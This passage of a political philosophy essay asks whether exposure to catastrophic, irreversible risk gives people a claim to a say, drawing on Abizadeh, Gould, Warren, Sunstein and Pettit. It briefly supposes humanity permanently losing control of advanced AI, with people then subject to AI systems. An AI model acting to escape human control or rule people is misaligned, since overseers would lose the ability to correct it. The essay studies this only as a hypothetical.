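The impact reading therefore easily reaches beyond the state. If people have claims of justice against whatever institutions pervasively affect their life chances, then outsiders have such claims against one country's institutions when the effects on them are profound, even if there is no world government or other global institution. Abizadeh imagines two societies with no trade or travel between them, one of which pollutes the air and poisons the lakes downstream. Although the two societies don't cooperate, the polluters can still ruin the others' lives. His main real example is border control. Many people sell everything they own and risk death to get past it, which suggests that it affects their life chances a good deal.

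G. A. Cohen noticed that if institutions matter because of their impact, as the impact reading holds, then individual actions with as much impact should matter too. This was awkward for Rawls, who wanted special principles for institutions. It suits the exposure argument better, since that argument has to cover private companies and a billionaire who fires sulphur into the atmosphere, but it also makes a careless driver harder to exclude.

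Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel used the coercion reading to argue that a state owes a special concern about inequality only to its own people, because those are the people it coerces. Abizadeh replies that states routinely coerce foreigners at their borders. Nagel added the condition that the state must coerce people in their own name, and border guards don't claim to act in the name of those they turn away. Abizadeh thinks this condition has a perverse result, because a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by no longer pretending to act for his subjects. Defenders of the exposure argument could say something similar about a power that endangers people without addressing them. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Abizadeh's tyrant does coerce his subjects.

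Rawls later gave another reason for focusing on the basic structure, and *Cosmopolitanism and the Evolution of Institutions* (2025) builds on it. Suppose all landowners leave their land to their own children. Each bequest may be fair, but after several generations a few families could own nearly everything, and everyone else would have to accept those families' terms. No sensible rule for individual parents would prevent this, so society needs institutions that do. The article argues that trade has created the same problem between countries for much of human history. If that is right, principles of distributive justice have applied globally for a very long time, whether or not there were global institutions to carry them out.

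This supports the view that justice applies across borders, but it supports the exposure argument less than the impact reading does. Nobody chooses the combined effect of all the bequests, so no person or group controls the life prospects of the landless, yet the landless still have a complaint about those prospects.

### From a fair share to a say

The debate about the basic structure concerns distributive justice, or who should have how much of what. Abizadeh concludes that principles comparing how well people fare apply to the whole world, but he doesn't conclude that foreigners should vote. The polluting society might give the people downstream a fair share by cleaning up the lakes and paying them generously every year, without giving them any say in what it does.

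Rawls put the right to vote under a principle of equal basic liberties, and income and wealth under a separate principle with lower priority. He considered a bargain in which people give up some political rights for large economic gains, but his ranking of the principles rules it out. The ranking protects the votes of people who are already citizens, but it is less help in deciding whether the people downstream should have a vote at all.

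One argument for giving people a say is that those without one rarely keep a fair share for long. This is plausible, but it treats the say as a safeguard, which people could do without if they had a better one. Gould (2024) makes a more direct argument in *The All-Affected Principle and Labor Rights*. She holds that people have equal claims to the conditions they need to develop over their lives, including material means, security and freedom from domination. Because so much of what people can become depends on these conditions, she thinks they also need some shared access to decisions about them. For Gould, justice itself requires that people have a say. Someone who thinks justice is only about how people end up will not accept this.

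The exposure argument is less direct. Its first step is that high stakes make people subject to a decision, and its second is that, by the all-subjected principle, they should therefore have a say in it. The first step requires a reason to think that whoever controls people's basic life prospects governs them, and neither Rawls nor Abizadeh provides one.

### How high the stakes must be

Shapiro's list of basic interests includes things like food and health, as well as the abilities people need to function in the economy, technology and political system they live under, so it can grow. For example, reading matters more to a nurse today than it did to a medieval ploughman. When these interests are at stake, Shapiro would insist more strongly that people take part in decisions and have rights to oppose them. He doesn't think domination is limited to cases involving basic interests, because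 a person who blackmails someone over a secret affair can dominate them too.

Gould thinks people have a right to democratic input when a decision could seriously affect their ability to fulfil their basic human rights, which secure the conditions for any human activity. She distinguishes these from human rights that help people flourish, which she also considers essential. This input can range from a hearing to a full and equal vote.

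In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), Warren refers instead to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. Self-determination includes governing with others, so someone could lose much of it while remaining rich and healthy. Warren holds that a person's claim to a say in a decision grows with its effect on them, so he sets no fixed threshold above the level of trivial effects.

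To see where these thresholds differ, suppose the central bank of a large country sharply raises interest rates to reduce inflation at home. The government of a smaller country has borrowed heavily in the large country's currency. Its debt payments go up, its own currency falls, and it has to cut spending. The table applies the three thresholds to four invented people in the smaller country.

| Person | What happens | Shapiro | Gould | Warren |
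|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with diabetes | Her clinic can't afford imported insulin | Yes | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Student | The state cancels her university grant | Yes, if she needs the degree to earn a living | Probably not | Yes |
| Prosperous voter | Parliament abandons the budget she voted for | No | Probably not | Yes, to some degree |
| Wealthy investor | He loses a tenth of his savings | No | No | No |

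Shapiro, Gould and Warren agree about the patient and the investor. The student is a borderline case for Shapiro, and Gould could include her only by counting university among the conditions for any human activity. They differ most clearly about the voter. She has lost nothing she needs to live well, but she and her fellow citizens have less control over how their country spends its money, and Warren's idea of self-determination covers that kind of loss.

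These differences matter for only part of catastrophic AI risk. Mass death would meet the threshold on every account. But a lasting loss of human control might leave people safe, healthy and well fed, and what they would have lost is easiest to explain on Warren's account.

The table does not show that Gould and Warren ask how a decision affects people, while Shapiro asks who controls the resources they need. In the patient's case, the bank controls the supply of a currency her country needs to buy insulin, but her own health ministry decides which imports to cut, and earlier governments decided to borrow abroad. She clearly has a basic interest at stake, but she may not be in the bank's power.

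Shapiro's theory also leaves her position as a foreigner uncertain. A reviewer of his *Democratic Justice* in The American Prospect complained that he had neglected people outside the United States whom American decisions harm, for example through bombing or the dumping of toxic waste. The reviewer thought such decisions violate democratic justice when the people harmed have no say, but admitted that without a federated world government nobody can make foreign policy properly accountable to them.

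### When an effect becomes control

Valentini (2009), in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, tries to separate the effects people must answer for from those they merely cause. She thinks defining coercion as a command backed by a threat is too narrow, partly because it excludes European and US farm subsidies that put foreign producers out of business. Under her definition, an agent coerces someone if it foreseeably and avoidably places nontrivial limits on their freedom, compared with the freedom they would have had without its intervention.

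The head of a company who knowingly dismisses half the staff coerces them, even if he regrets it and the company would otherwise fail. He may be justified, but he owes them an explanation. A woman who locks her flatmate out by leaving home, not knowing that the flatmate's keys are inside, doesn't coerce her.

On this definition, the country that dumps its grain coerces the ruined farmer. Anyone who combined the definition with the coercion version of the all-subjected principle would have to give the farmer a vote in that country. Valentini doesn't suggest this. She wants to identify conduct that calls for justification under principles of justice, and people have to justify many things to those they don't rule. The company head owes the staff he dismissed an explanation, but it would be strange to say that dismissing them made him their ruler.

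Control also requires more than responsibility. To control an outcome, someone has to be able to make it more or less likely by choosing differently, and has to know this. A negligent dam owner who doesn't know what his gates can do may be responsible for a flood, but he doesn't control it. One can measure how much difference a decision-maker's choice makes as follows:

**range of control = chance of harm under the most dangerous option − chance of harm under the safest option**

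Suppose a family has a 90% chance of drowning if the dam's operator opens all the gates and a 0.1% chance if the operator keeps them shut, a range of 89.9 percentage points. Suppose also that the patient has a 5% chance of going without insulin if the central bank chooses its highest plausible interest rate and a 2% chance if it chooses its lowest. That range is only 3 points, so it seems odd to say that the bank controls whether she gets insulin.

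But if 100,000 patients are in her position, about 3,000 more of them will go without insulin at the highest rate than at the lowest. The bank's economists may be fairly sure of this without knowing who the 3,000 will be. So the bank can have a lot of control over how many patients suffer while having very little over what happens to any particular one. The premise is about each person's prospects, and a prospect is a kind of chance, so the bank does control her prospects a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that domination comes in degrees, and control evidently does too. The exposure argument has no threshold for how much control is enough.

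The range also depends on which options count. It is more sensible to count only what the decision-maker could do without somebody else stopping it than to count everything physically possible. If every physically possible act counted, almost anyone with a car would control whether the nearest pedestrian lives. A central bank could in theory set interest rates at 80%, but its legal mandate and staff would probably prevent this, so this option would not count.

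### Suitors, surgeons, a driver and a dam

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objects to giving people a say in whatever affects them. In his example, several people want to marry a woman who loves someone else. Her choice may affect them deeply, but they are not entitled to help make it. Warren replies that an interest in marrying a particular person is not an essential interest in self-development or self-determination, but letting the suitors decide would take an essential choice about her own life away from her. Warren thinks the point of democracy is self-government by people of equal worth, which the suitors would violate by deciding for her, so he sees no conflict here between democracy and liberty.

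The exposure argument can give much the same answer, since the rejected suitors can still live, stay healthy and shape their lives without her. But this answer fails if we change the story. Suppose that unless she marries one suitor, a refugee, the government will deport him to a country where he will probably be killed. Her decision now controls whether he survives, she knows it, and he may have no other way to avoid deportation. He still has no right to a vote on whom she marries.

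Valentini's comparison with what would have happened otherwise helps here. If the woman had never met the refugee, the government would still be about to deport him. She can rescue him, but she isn't the source of the danger, so it makes sense for him to demand a say from the government. On this view, a power controls someone's basic life prospects in the relevant sense only if it can make those prospects worse than they would be without it.

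But this restriction also affects the case of Lazyland's reservoir. If Bureaucracia's dam holds back a river that used to reach Lazyland, Bureaucracia can make the Lazylanders worse off than they would be without it. If the water is rain that fell on Bureaucracia and would never have reached Lazyland, Bureaucracia is more like the woman who could marry the refugee. Yet the Lazylanders would depend just as much on its yearly vote in both cases. Shapiro would probably see power in both, since Bureaucracia controls a resource they need either way. People who share his view need another explanation of the refugee case. The obvious one is that a woman's choice of whom to marry is her own business in a way that a government's management of a reservoir is not.

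Nozick extended his point about personal choices to states, so that a country could refuse outsiders a say much as the woman refuses her suitors. Warren answers that democracy is ultimately about individuals, and that states are justified by what they do for individuals' self-development and self-determination. So a state can't claim the kind of privacy a person has in choosing whom to marry.

During an operation, a surgeon has nearly complete control over the patient's life. The patient is unconscious and can't leave, and the surgeon knows that one cut could kill. Yet the surgeon doesn't rule the patient. Most patients have agreed to the operation, but that can't fully explain this, because an unconscious patient brought in after a crash has agreed to nothing. It seems more important that the surgeon must act for the patient's benefit, has to answer to a hospital and the courts, and will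 be finished in a few hours. If a prison doctor could operate on inmates however he liked for ten years, it would be much more natural to say that they lived under his rule.

A driver who looks at his phone and hits a pedestrian, who never walks again, has an enormous and lasting effect on her life. He could have foreseen and avoided the harm, so he is responsible for it. But he didn't choose whether she would walk again, and before the crash he had no power over her that other drivers lacked. She is entitled to compensation and perhaps to see him prosecuted, but not to a vote on where he drives next. If anyone has lasting control over how dangerous the roads are, it is the people who make and enforce the traffic laws.

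The dam operator is the best candidate for rule because he can flood the valley on any day he chooses, knows this, and may keep the job for thirty years. If he could flood it only by accident, such as by falling asleep against a lever, he would be more like the driver. It also matters how much freedom the job gives him. If a manual tells him exactly when to open each gate, and his employer would notice at once if he ignored it, then whoever writes the manual has most of the control. If nobody checks what he does, the families below may start trying to win his favor.

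Duration seems to matter because people who live under a lasting power, like Pettit's slave with an indulgent master, have to take the holder's moods and plans into account. They may flatter the holder or avoid saying anything that might offend. A pedestrian has little time to do this when a driver suddenly comes round a corner. Rawls's basic structure also affects people throughout their lives, and Blake's theory, as Abizadeh sets it out, concerns ongoing coercion.

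If control has to last, we should distinguish how long someone has a power from how long its effects continue. The driver's power over the pedestrian lasts a second or two, though its effects last for the rest of her life. A dam operator who keeps the gates shut for thirty years has a lasting power with no harmful effects. A power can also be lasting even if its holder can use it only once. If the operator opens the gates once, on his final day, the flood comes from a single decision, but the families downstream lived under his power to make it for all thirty years.

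### Weighing interests and sharing decisions

Even lasting control over basic life prospects may not create a claim to share in decisions. A defendant in a criminal trial may face twenty years in prison. She can't leave, and the judge knows what a long sentence would do to her, yet nobody thinks she should vote on it. If anything, her stake is a reason to exclude her, because she would find it difficult to judge her own case fairly. Miller's job candidates had a claim to fair consideration but not to a seat on the selection committee, and the same seems to be true of people with far more to lose. High stakes may show only that decision-makers must give great weight to people's interests.

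Gould has part of an answer. She thinks decision-makers need to hear from distant people about their interests and needs, and that imagining the effects on them, as stakeholder theory often recommends, isn't enough. The patient with diabetes knows things about living through an insulin shortage that a foreign banker probably doesn't. But this supports a right to be heard, which the defendant also has. In some cases where outsiders can expect to be more affected than the people deciding, Gould would also give them full rights of participation or representation. The defendant has more at stake than the judge, however, so something else must explain why the defendant shouldn't help decide.

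The American Prospect's reviewer makes a different point, that even the most benevolent autocracy fails to respect people as free and equal citizens. A ruler who weighed everyone's interests perfectly would still treat their agreement as unimportant. This seems right about autocrats, but they already rule, so the point can't be used to show that someone who controls people's prospects in some other way is ruling them.

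The best reply is that leaving a judge to weigh a defendant's interests is reasonable partly because other people can correct the judge, and some of them answer to the defendant. If she is a citizen, she had a chance to influence the laws the judge applies. She can appeal, and voters can change the law if judges keep handing out absurd sentences. An unsupervised dam operator may also try to weigh the interests of the families downstream, but if he does it badly, they can only ask him to do it better. The higher the stakes, the less reasonable it is to ask people to rely on that.

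This reply is incomplete. A foreign tourist on trial has had no influence on the law, and most people would be satisfied if he got a fair trial. But he benefits from being tried in the same courts as citizens, who therefore have a reason to keep those courts decent. The patient with diabetes has less protection of this kind, because high interest rates can benefit voters in the bank's country while harming her.

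The reply also wouldn't entitle the patient to vote on each of the bank's decisions, such as next month's interest rate, which ordinary citizens of the bank's own country don't do either. At most, it would entitle her to some influence over the bank's mandate, for example over whether the bank must take account of serious harm abroad. Her claim would come mainly from the lack of any check on the bank that is accountable to people like her, and the threat to her health would determine how strong that check should be.

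## What irreversibility adds

The Lazylanders might accept depending on a neighbour's reservoir if a wet year could always make up for a dry one. The third premise of the exposure argument concerns cases where nothing can make up for what happens. According to this premise, irreversibility removes the options that people who can't move away would otherwise have, such as waiting, repeal and compensation. Whether this is true depends on what makes something irreversible.

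### Lost options and irreplaceable things

In one sense everything is irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis all afternoon instead of working and never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it doesn't call for a special principle. Sunstein thinks that people who worry about irreversible harm usually mean one of two narrower things.

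Irreversibility may mean the loss of future options. A decision is irreversible in this sense if people can't recover what they lost, so they can't choose differently once they know more. It may also mean the loss of something irreplaceable. If a dam destroys a wild river, engineers could dig a new channel and fill it with the same amount of water, but neither that nor money would satisfy someone who valued the river for its history. Sunstein argues that people don't value a river or a child in the way they value money, so a payment can't simply replace one. He doesn't claim that such things are infinitely valuable, since even loving parents take only some of the precautions that would make their children safer.

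These two kinds of loss rule out different remedies. Waiting and repeal no longer help once a decision has destroyed options, and compensation doesn't help much when it has destroyed something irreplaceable. If a mine permanently poisons a farmer's well, he loses the option of using it, but piped water may serve him equally well. If the mine kills his daughter, the company can pay him but can't make up for her death. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough.

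Irreversibility also comes in degrees. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, calls consequences strictly irreversible if nobody could undo them, and irreversible in practice if undoing them would be possible but far too expensive. Nuclear waste is his main example of the first kind. Currency reforms and the change from a planned to a market economy are examples of the second.

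### Repealing a decision and undoing its effects

Andrae also distinguishes between revising a decision and reversing its consequences. Germany's parliament voted to phase out nuclear power in 2002, extended the reactors' operating lives in 2010 and changed course again in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors closed in 2023. Parliament revised its decision twice, but the country will have to store the waste safely for thousands of years whatever any parliament decides.

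Something the law makes permanent can also be undone in practice. The German constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. No majority can legally revise this rule, but a successful coup could destroy what it protects within a week.

The exposure argument depends mainly on consequences. If a factory's waste has given someone cancer, a later ban on dumping doesn't cure them. Likewise, a company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can change its policy afterwards but can't count on getting the copies back.

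### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined officials deciding whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging. The officials don't yet know how much the forest will be worth to people, but they may find out. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance of finding out gives the officials an extra reason not to log it yet. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that planners who replace each uncertain benefit with its average will choose irreversible options too often.

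To see why, suppose a town can clear a forest for farmland now, or keep it and decide again in ten years. Farmland would bring in 50 million dollars a decade. The forest would bring in 40 million from tourism this decade and either 90 million or nothing the next, with equal chances, depending on where a new railway goes. The town will know the route before it has to decide again.

On average, the forest will bring in 45 million next decade, so farmland looks better in both decades. But if the town keeps the forest for now, it can decide next decade, when it knows whether the railway brings visitors. If visitors come, the town can keep the forest and get 90 million. If not, it can clear the forest and get 50 million. The average is 70 million.

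| Choice now | Can the town restore the forest later? | This decade | Next decade, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the forest | No | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Clear the forest | Yes, at no cost | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Keep the forest | Not needed | 40 | 70 | 110 |

If the town can restore the forest, it should clear it now. If it can't, it should wait, even though the benefits and the odds are the same. The difference comes from what economists call option value:

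**option value = average result if the town can choose after learning more − average result if it is stuck with its first choice**

In this example, the value is 70 − 50, or 20 million. Keeping the forest costs the town only 10 million this decade, so waiting is worth it. If the town were not going to learn anything in the next ten years, this value would be zero, and the town should clear the forest at once.

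Option value doesn't always favour caution, because every choice may be irreversible in some way. Sunstein points out that money spent on cutting carbon emissions can't be recovered, and that some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Deciding whether to act or wait requires comparing the size and likelihood of the losses on each side.

All this is advice for whoever is deciding. A hermit who owned the forest and had no neighbours would have the same reason to wait as the town. If a company owned it, waiting would preserve the company's options, but villagers who relied on the forest for firewood might have no more say in ten years than they have now.

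*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) leaves a similar gap. It applies the precautionary principle to AI and argues that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI despite scientific uncertainty, because delay could have irreversible consequences. If so, people have a claim to protection. But that claim doesn't show that they are ruled by whoever creates the risk, since governments also owe people protection from reckless drivers, who don't rule the people they endanger.

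### Losing a vote for good

People who vote against a law and lose still have to obey it. This seems fair partly because they may win the next election and repeal it. The political scientist Adam Przeworski wrote in 1991, in a line Andrae quotes, that "the essential feature of democracy is that nothing is decided definitively". When a decision has permanent effects, the losers have to live with those effects even if they win every later election.

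This argument had practical importance in West Germany in the early 1980s, when the country was building nuclear power stations and NATO planned to station new American nuclear missiles there if arms talks with the Soviet Union failed. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and some deliberately broke the law. *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the Limits of Majority Democracy"; Guggenberger and Offe 1984) collected essays on majority rule. Claus Offe thought majority rule presupposed that later majorities could correct earlier mistakes. Andrae quotes him as saying that nuclear waste would shape the living conditions of future generations for millennia, "literally as a fact of nature". He saw military and armaments decisions as similar.

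Some critics went further and held that people had agreed to majority rule only for ordinary conflicts, and that it didn't bind a minority that believed its survival or freedom was at stake. The legal philosopher Reinhold Zippelius replied in *Zur Rechtfertigung des Mehrheitsprinzips in der Demokratie* (1987) that a society most needs a binding procedure for questions of survival, because people are more likely to start a civil war over these than over minor disagreements. If the majority can't settle them, he argued, some minority that thinks it knows better will, and other minorities can claim to know better too.

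Zippelius gives a good reason to let the majority decide, but part of his defence depends on decisions being reversible. He describes democracy as a process of trial and error with revisable decisions, in which today's minority may be tomorrow's majority. If the outcome is irreversible, the minority loses its chance to reverse it, and only his argument about avoiding civil war still applies. He also says that people who fundamentally reject a political system must be free to emigrate. Emigrating would have helped a West German who hated the tax laws, but someone afraid of nuclear war in central Europe would have had to move much farther to escape it.

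Another reply is that blocking a decision is also a decision. If a minority could have vetoed the missiles, the majority would have had to live without them, and it feared the consequences could be just as permanent. The legal scholar Martin Kriele raised a related problem in *Die Rechtfertigungsmodelle des Widerstands* (1983). He thought the right to life could justify unlawful resistance to the missiles only if the resistance made nuclear war less likely. But if Soviet leaders expected protesters to stop the missiles, they would have less reason to make concessions, and NATO might then deploy the missiles after all.

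The deployment proved reversible, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap these missiles and had destroyed them by 1991. But the decision to deploy them had exposed people to the risk of an irreversible outcome, the nuclear war that the protesters feared.

Reversibility can't be a strict condition of majority rule, because almost every important decision has some permanent effects. A health budget influences which patients get treatment in time, and children who went to bad schools don't get their childhood back when voters elect a better government. If the losers could reject every such decision, there would be little left to vote on.

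Some permanent rules also protect the losers. Germany's ban on abolishing democracy stops a majority from taking away the minority's chance to win later. Sunstein calls the benefit of binding oneself in this way "precommitment value". The argument from reversibility is therefore most convincing when a permanent decision does the losers grave harm or prevents them from contesting later decisions.

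Even then, the argument concerns people who are already subject to the majority's decisions because they live under its laws. Permanent effects make the majority's rule over them harder to justify. The farmer ruined by another country's grain exports never had a chance to win the next election there, so the argument can't explain how permanent effects would make him subject to that country.

### People not yet born

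Future generations can't vote on present decisions, and by the time they can vote, it may be too late to change the effects. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson wrote that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. He used mortality tables to estimate that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. According to the political theorist Stephen Holmes, whom Andrae cites, by the end of the eighteenth century many theorists opposed attempts to bind later generations.

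Jefferson anticipated the objection that later generations could repeal any law they disliked. He answered that repeal is difficult in practice because legislatures represent people unequally and factions and bribery obstruct it. A law that should have lapsed can therefore survive without majority support. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, such as winning the war of independence, and that a government with a fixed expiry date would risk turmoil.

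In his 2020 dissertation, also called *Who Should Decide?*, Andreas Bengtson argues that present decisions can subject people who don't exist yet. In one of his examples, a country decides that everyone born after 1 January 2025 must do a year's military service at nineteen. The purpose is to teach them discipline for their own good, since the country already has enough soldiers. Bengtson argues that this decision subjects future people, so they have a claim to a say in it under the all-subjected principle. He says the same of a constitution that takes options away from later generations because the present generation doesn't trust them to choose wisely.

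But both examples involve rules, which need living people to apply them. When the first conscripts turn nineteen, the officials who call them up will be alive, and so will the members of parliament who could stop the call-up. The conscripts may therefore be subject to the people who keep the law in force, rather than to past voters, who can't send anybody to prison.

Nuclear waste restricts people without anyone having to enforce the restriction, so it may bind people in the year 4000 more reliably than any constitution could. Yet it seems less like a way of ruling them, because the people who buried it will be long dead by then. They will have no control over the waste, and nobody will be able to flatter or appease them.

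Bengtson rejects the all-subjected principle. He explores instead the view that democracy is valuable because it is part of relating to one another as equals. He thinks people alive now don't have the kind of social relationship with future people that this requires, so future people should have no part in present decisions, even about the climate. One can agree and still think the living owe future people a great deal. Human extinction is a different case, because there would be no later generations for anyone to rule.

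### Laws that parliaments can repeal

Subjection does not require irreversibility. Drivers have to obey a speed limit today even if parliament could abolish it next week. Laws are the standard example of rule, and parliaments can repeal almost all of them. Defenders of the exposure argument can accept this, since they claim only that irreversibility removes the ways out.

But repealable laws also make it harder to see how irreversibility could create subjection, because being able to change the rules is a large part of having power over people. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because he can repeal them whenever he likes. Someone who does something irreversible, by contrast, gives up the power to undo it.

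Suppose the water Lazyland needs from Bureaucracia comes down a river. Bureaucracia might vote every year on how much to let through, or it might vote only once, on whether to dig a canal that would permanently divert the river. The Lazylanders have more to fear before that single vote than before any of the yearly ones.

Now suppose Bureaucracia builds the canal. It has done the Lazylanders a terrible wrong, but it has no more decisions to make about their water. Under the yearly votes, they would have depended on Bureaucracia indefinitely and had to keep lobbying it and trying not to offend it. So they seem less subject to Bureaucracia after it builds the canal, whereas they should be most subject to it then if irreversibility created subjection.

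### When nobody is left to rule

Decisions that kill everyone are the most extreme case of this problem. A master who kills his slave has done the worst thing he could do to him, but he no longer rules him. Similarly, human extinction would leave nobody to obey, complain or vote. The timing therefore seems to be a problem for the exposure argument, because nothing irreversible has happened before the catastrophe and nobody can be subject to anything after it.

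A defender can reply that people are subject to the decision-maker while they are exposed, before the outcome. If the dam operator drowns the families downstream, his power over them ends, but he had it until then. This reply solves the timing problem if exposure to a risk counts before any harm occurs, which is the argument's next premise. It also means that someone's power to do something irreversible to people is enough to make them subject, even if nothing irreversible has happened.

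The reply is also needed for catastrophes that people survive. If humanity permanently lost control of advanced AI, people could still be ruled, but the companies that built the AI would probably have lost control of it too. People might then be subject to the AI systems, but it would be odd to say they were still subject to the companies. If they were ever subject to the companies' decisions, it was before the loss of control.

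### Courts that can correct their mistakes

It is hard to isolate what irreversibility adds while people are exposed, because permanent harms are usually worse than temporary ones. Sunstein describes irreversibility as a kind of amplifier of a harm's seriousness. People may therefore think that irreversibility makes someone subject to a decision when they are really responding to the higher stakes, which the premise about basic life prospects already covers.

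Suppose a country replaces the death penalty with life imprisonment. People on trial for murder are just as subject to its courts as they were before, but the courts' mistakes are now easier to correct. If new evidence shows that a prisoner is innocent, the courts can release him and award him compensation. Nobody can give him back the years he spent in prison, but the courts can still do much more for him than for someone the state has executed.

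This suggests that irreversibility removes remedies for subjection but doesn't create subjection. A defender of the exposure argument might object that remedies are ways to escape a power. If people become subject to a power when they can't escape it, taking away their last remedy could make them subject to it.

The effect of irreversibility depends on whether the people exposed to a decision could have used the lost remedy themselves. The farmer could hope for an end to the grain subsidy, but he couldn't bring it about. If a treaty made the subsidy permanent, he would lose that hope, but not a means of escape he controlled. Losing a right to compensation that he could enforce in court would be different, because he could have used the money to start again.

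Irreversibility can therefore be the last condition needed to trap people who had an effective remedy. Even then, they are subject to the decision only if the first premise is right that being trapped under a power over one's basic life prospects is enough for subjection. Irreversibility doesn't itself establish that premise.

Irreversibility matters more for when people need a say. Someone harmed by a reversible decision may be able to sue or campaign for its repeal afterwards. Many American states require an appeal court to review every death sentence before an execution, because a successful appeal afterwards would be useless to the prisoner. For the same reason, if people have a claim to a say in a decision that could kill them, they need that say before anyone carries out the decision.

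## Whether exposure to a risk counts before any harm

People who need a say in a dangerous decision before anyone carries it out can't base their claim on harm, because the decision hasn't harmed them yet and may never do so. The fourth premise of the exposure argument would give them another basis, since it holds that exposure to a sufficient chance of catastrophe counts before any harm occurs. The republican view of unused power seems to provide most of the support this premise needs, but it concerns harms that somebody could choose, and the premise also has to cover accidents.

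### A law that never passes

Sean Gray imagines the United States considering a law allowing heavy pollution to be pumped into Canada. Canadians seem entitled to a say, since their health is at stake. Then the government decides against the law. If only a decision's actual effects matter, the Canadians' claim now looks weaker. But the United States could still pass the law whenever it liked, and Gray thinks Canadians can object to that power itself. Goodin would also include the Canadians, because a possible decision might affect them, but Gray's objection is to the relationship between the two countries.

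Pettit gives the example of an employer who could fire a worker for speaking for or against the government but lets her say what she likes at election time. Like the slave with an indulgent master, she is unfree because she needs the employer's permission to speak. She would be unfree even if she learned of the employer's power only after it had ended.

On this view, Canadians are unfree in some respect before any pollution arrives. That doesn't automatically entitle them to vote in American elections. Gray thinks people sometimes need only enough rights and standing to be secure against domination. A treaty and a court able to enforce it might give them that security.

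### Choosing a harm and risking one

Suppose instead that the United States does not want to pollute Canada but licenses a chemical plant near the border. Each year the plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding and sending a poisonous cloud north. Any explosion would be an accident that nobody decided should happen.

The republican argument doesn't transfer easily to the plant, because probability matters differently there. Republicans hold that a slave is unfree no matter how unlikely an indulgent master is to interfere. But if engineers cut the chance of an explosion to one in a trillion, Canadians have almost nothing left to complain about. Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) describes republican unfreedom as being subject to a risk of arbitrary interference, which sounds closer to the plant case, but its examples are rogue police officers and sexual harassers, who choose what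 they do.

Still, by licensing the plant, the government chose to make Canadians live with the chance of an explosion, even though it doesn't choose whether one happens. Pettit's definition of interference covers this, because one way to interfere with a person's choice is to make an option more likely to have bad consequences. The plant makes living in a border town more dangerous. If the government can license such plants at will and Canadians have no way to stop it, it has unchecked power over their exposure even before anything explodes.

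Maheshwari and Nyholm defend a similar view in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022). One of their cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents slashed the tires of Google's experimental self-driving cars and threw rocks at them. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of a "beta test". Maheshwari and Nyholm think the residents were dominated even if no car ever hit them. The company and the state decided what risks the residents would face, and the residents depended on those decisions without any effective way to contest them.

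They think someone can dominate people by negligently exposing them to a risk. This is hard to reconcile with Pettit's requirement that a dominator know about its power, because a company can be negligent while having no idea that its cars are dangerous. The two views agree about a company that knows its cars might kill people but is careless about how likely this is.

A critic could reply that the domination existed before the risk. In another of Maheshwari and Nyholm's cases, contractors sent janitors to clean offices without telling them that people with the coronavirus had used the offices. The janitors were already under their employers' power, and the infection risk may have been just another use of it. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that the risk can deepen that power or extend it to a new part of the janitors' lives, such as their health. The Chandler case is more useful for the exposure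 argument because most residents had no earlier relationship with the company, so if it dominated them, it did so by controlling their exposure.

### What a risk does to someone it never harms

Philosophers who write about risk often discuss a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping friend. The gun doesn't fire, and the friend never finds out. Almost everyone agrees that he did something seriously wrong, but it is hard to say what he did to her.

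Professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of a harm by its severity. By that measure, someone who exposes another person to a risk has only raised the harm that person can expect. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, thinks this omits too much. Risking someone else's life to make a fortune is much worse than risking one's own, even if the probability and severity are the same. Hansson wants an account of who imposes a risk on whom, with what intention and with whose consent.

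Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on people sets back their interest in autonomy. He compares it to setting a trap on a path, which takes away walkers' option of going that way safely even if nobody steps in it. Ferretti (2016), in *Risk imposition and freedom*, makes a similar argument about freedom, which she measures by the range of actions a person can take unimpeded. If either is right, a risk can close off some of people's options, as laws also do.

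But the sleeping friend doesn't seem to have lost any options. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, points out that she wasn't choosing anything when the man pulled the trigger, and that in the morning she still had all the later choices he had risked taking away. Babies are another problem for the autonomy account, since they have no autonomous choices to lose, yet it is obviously wrong to play Russian roulette on them. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, found Oberdiek's explanation of how an unnoticed risk reduces autonomy inadequate. Bowen concludes that being at risk is rarely or never a harm in itself, though he agrees that imposing a risk matters morally.

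The analogy with the trap is even weaker for dangers that nobody can avoid. A trap on one path gives people a reason to take another. If a worldwide catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of killing a woman this decade whether she becomes a nurse or a sailor, it gives her no reason to prefer either job. It might make her less willing to train for ten years or save for retirement, but the effect would probably be small at 1 in 100, while at 1 in 2 it could change her whole life. The autonomy account therefore supports the premise best when the risk is very large.

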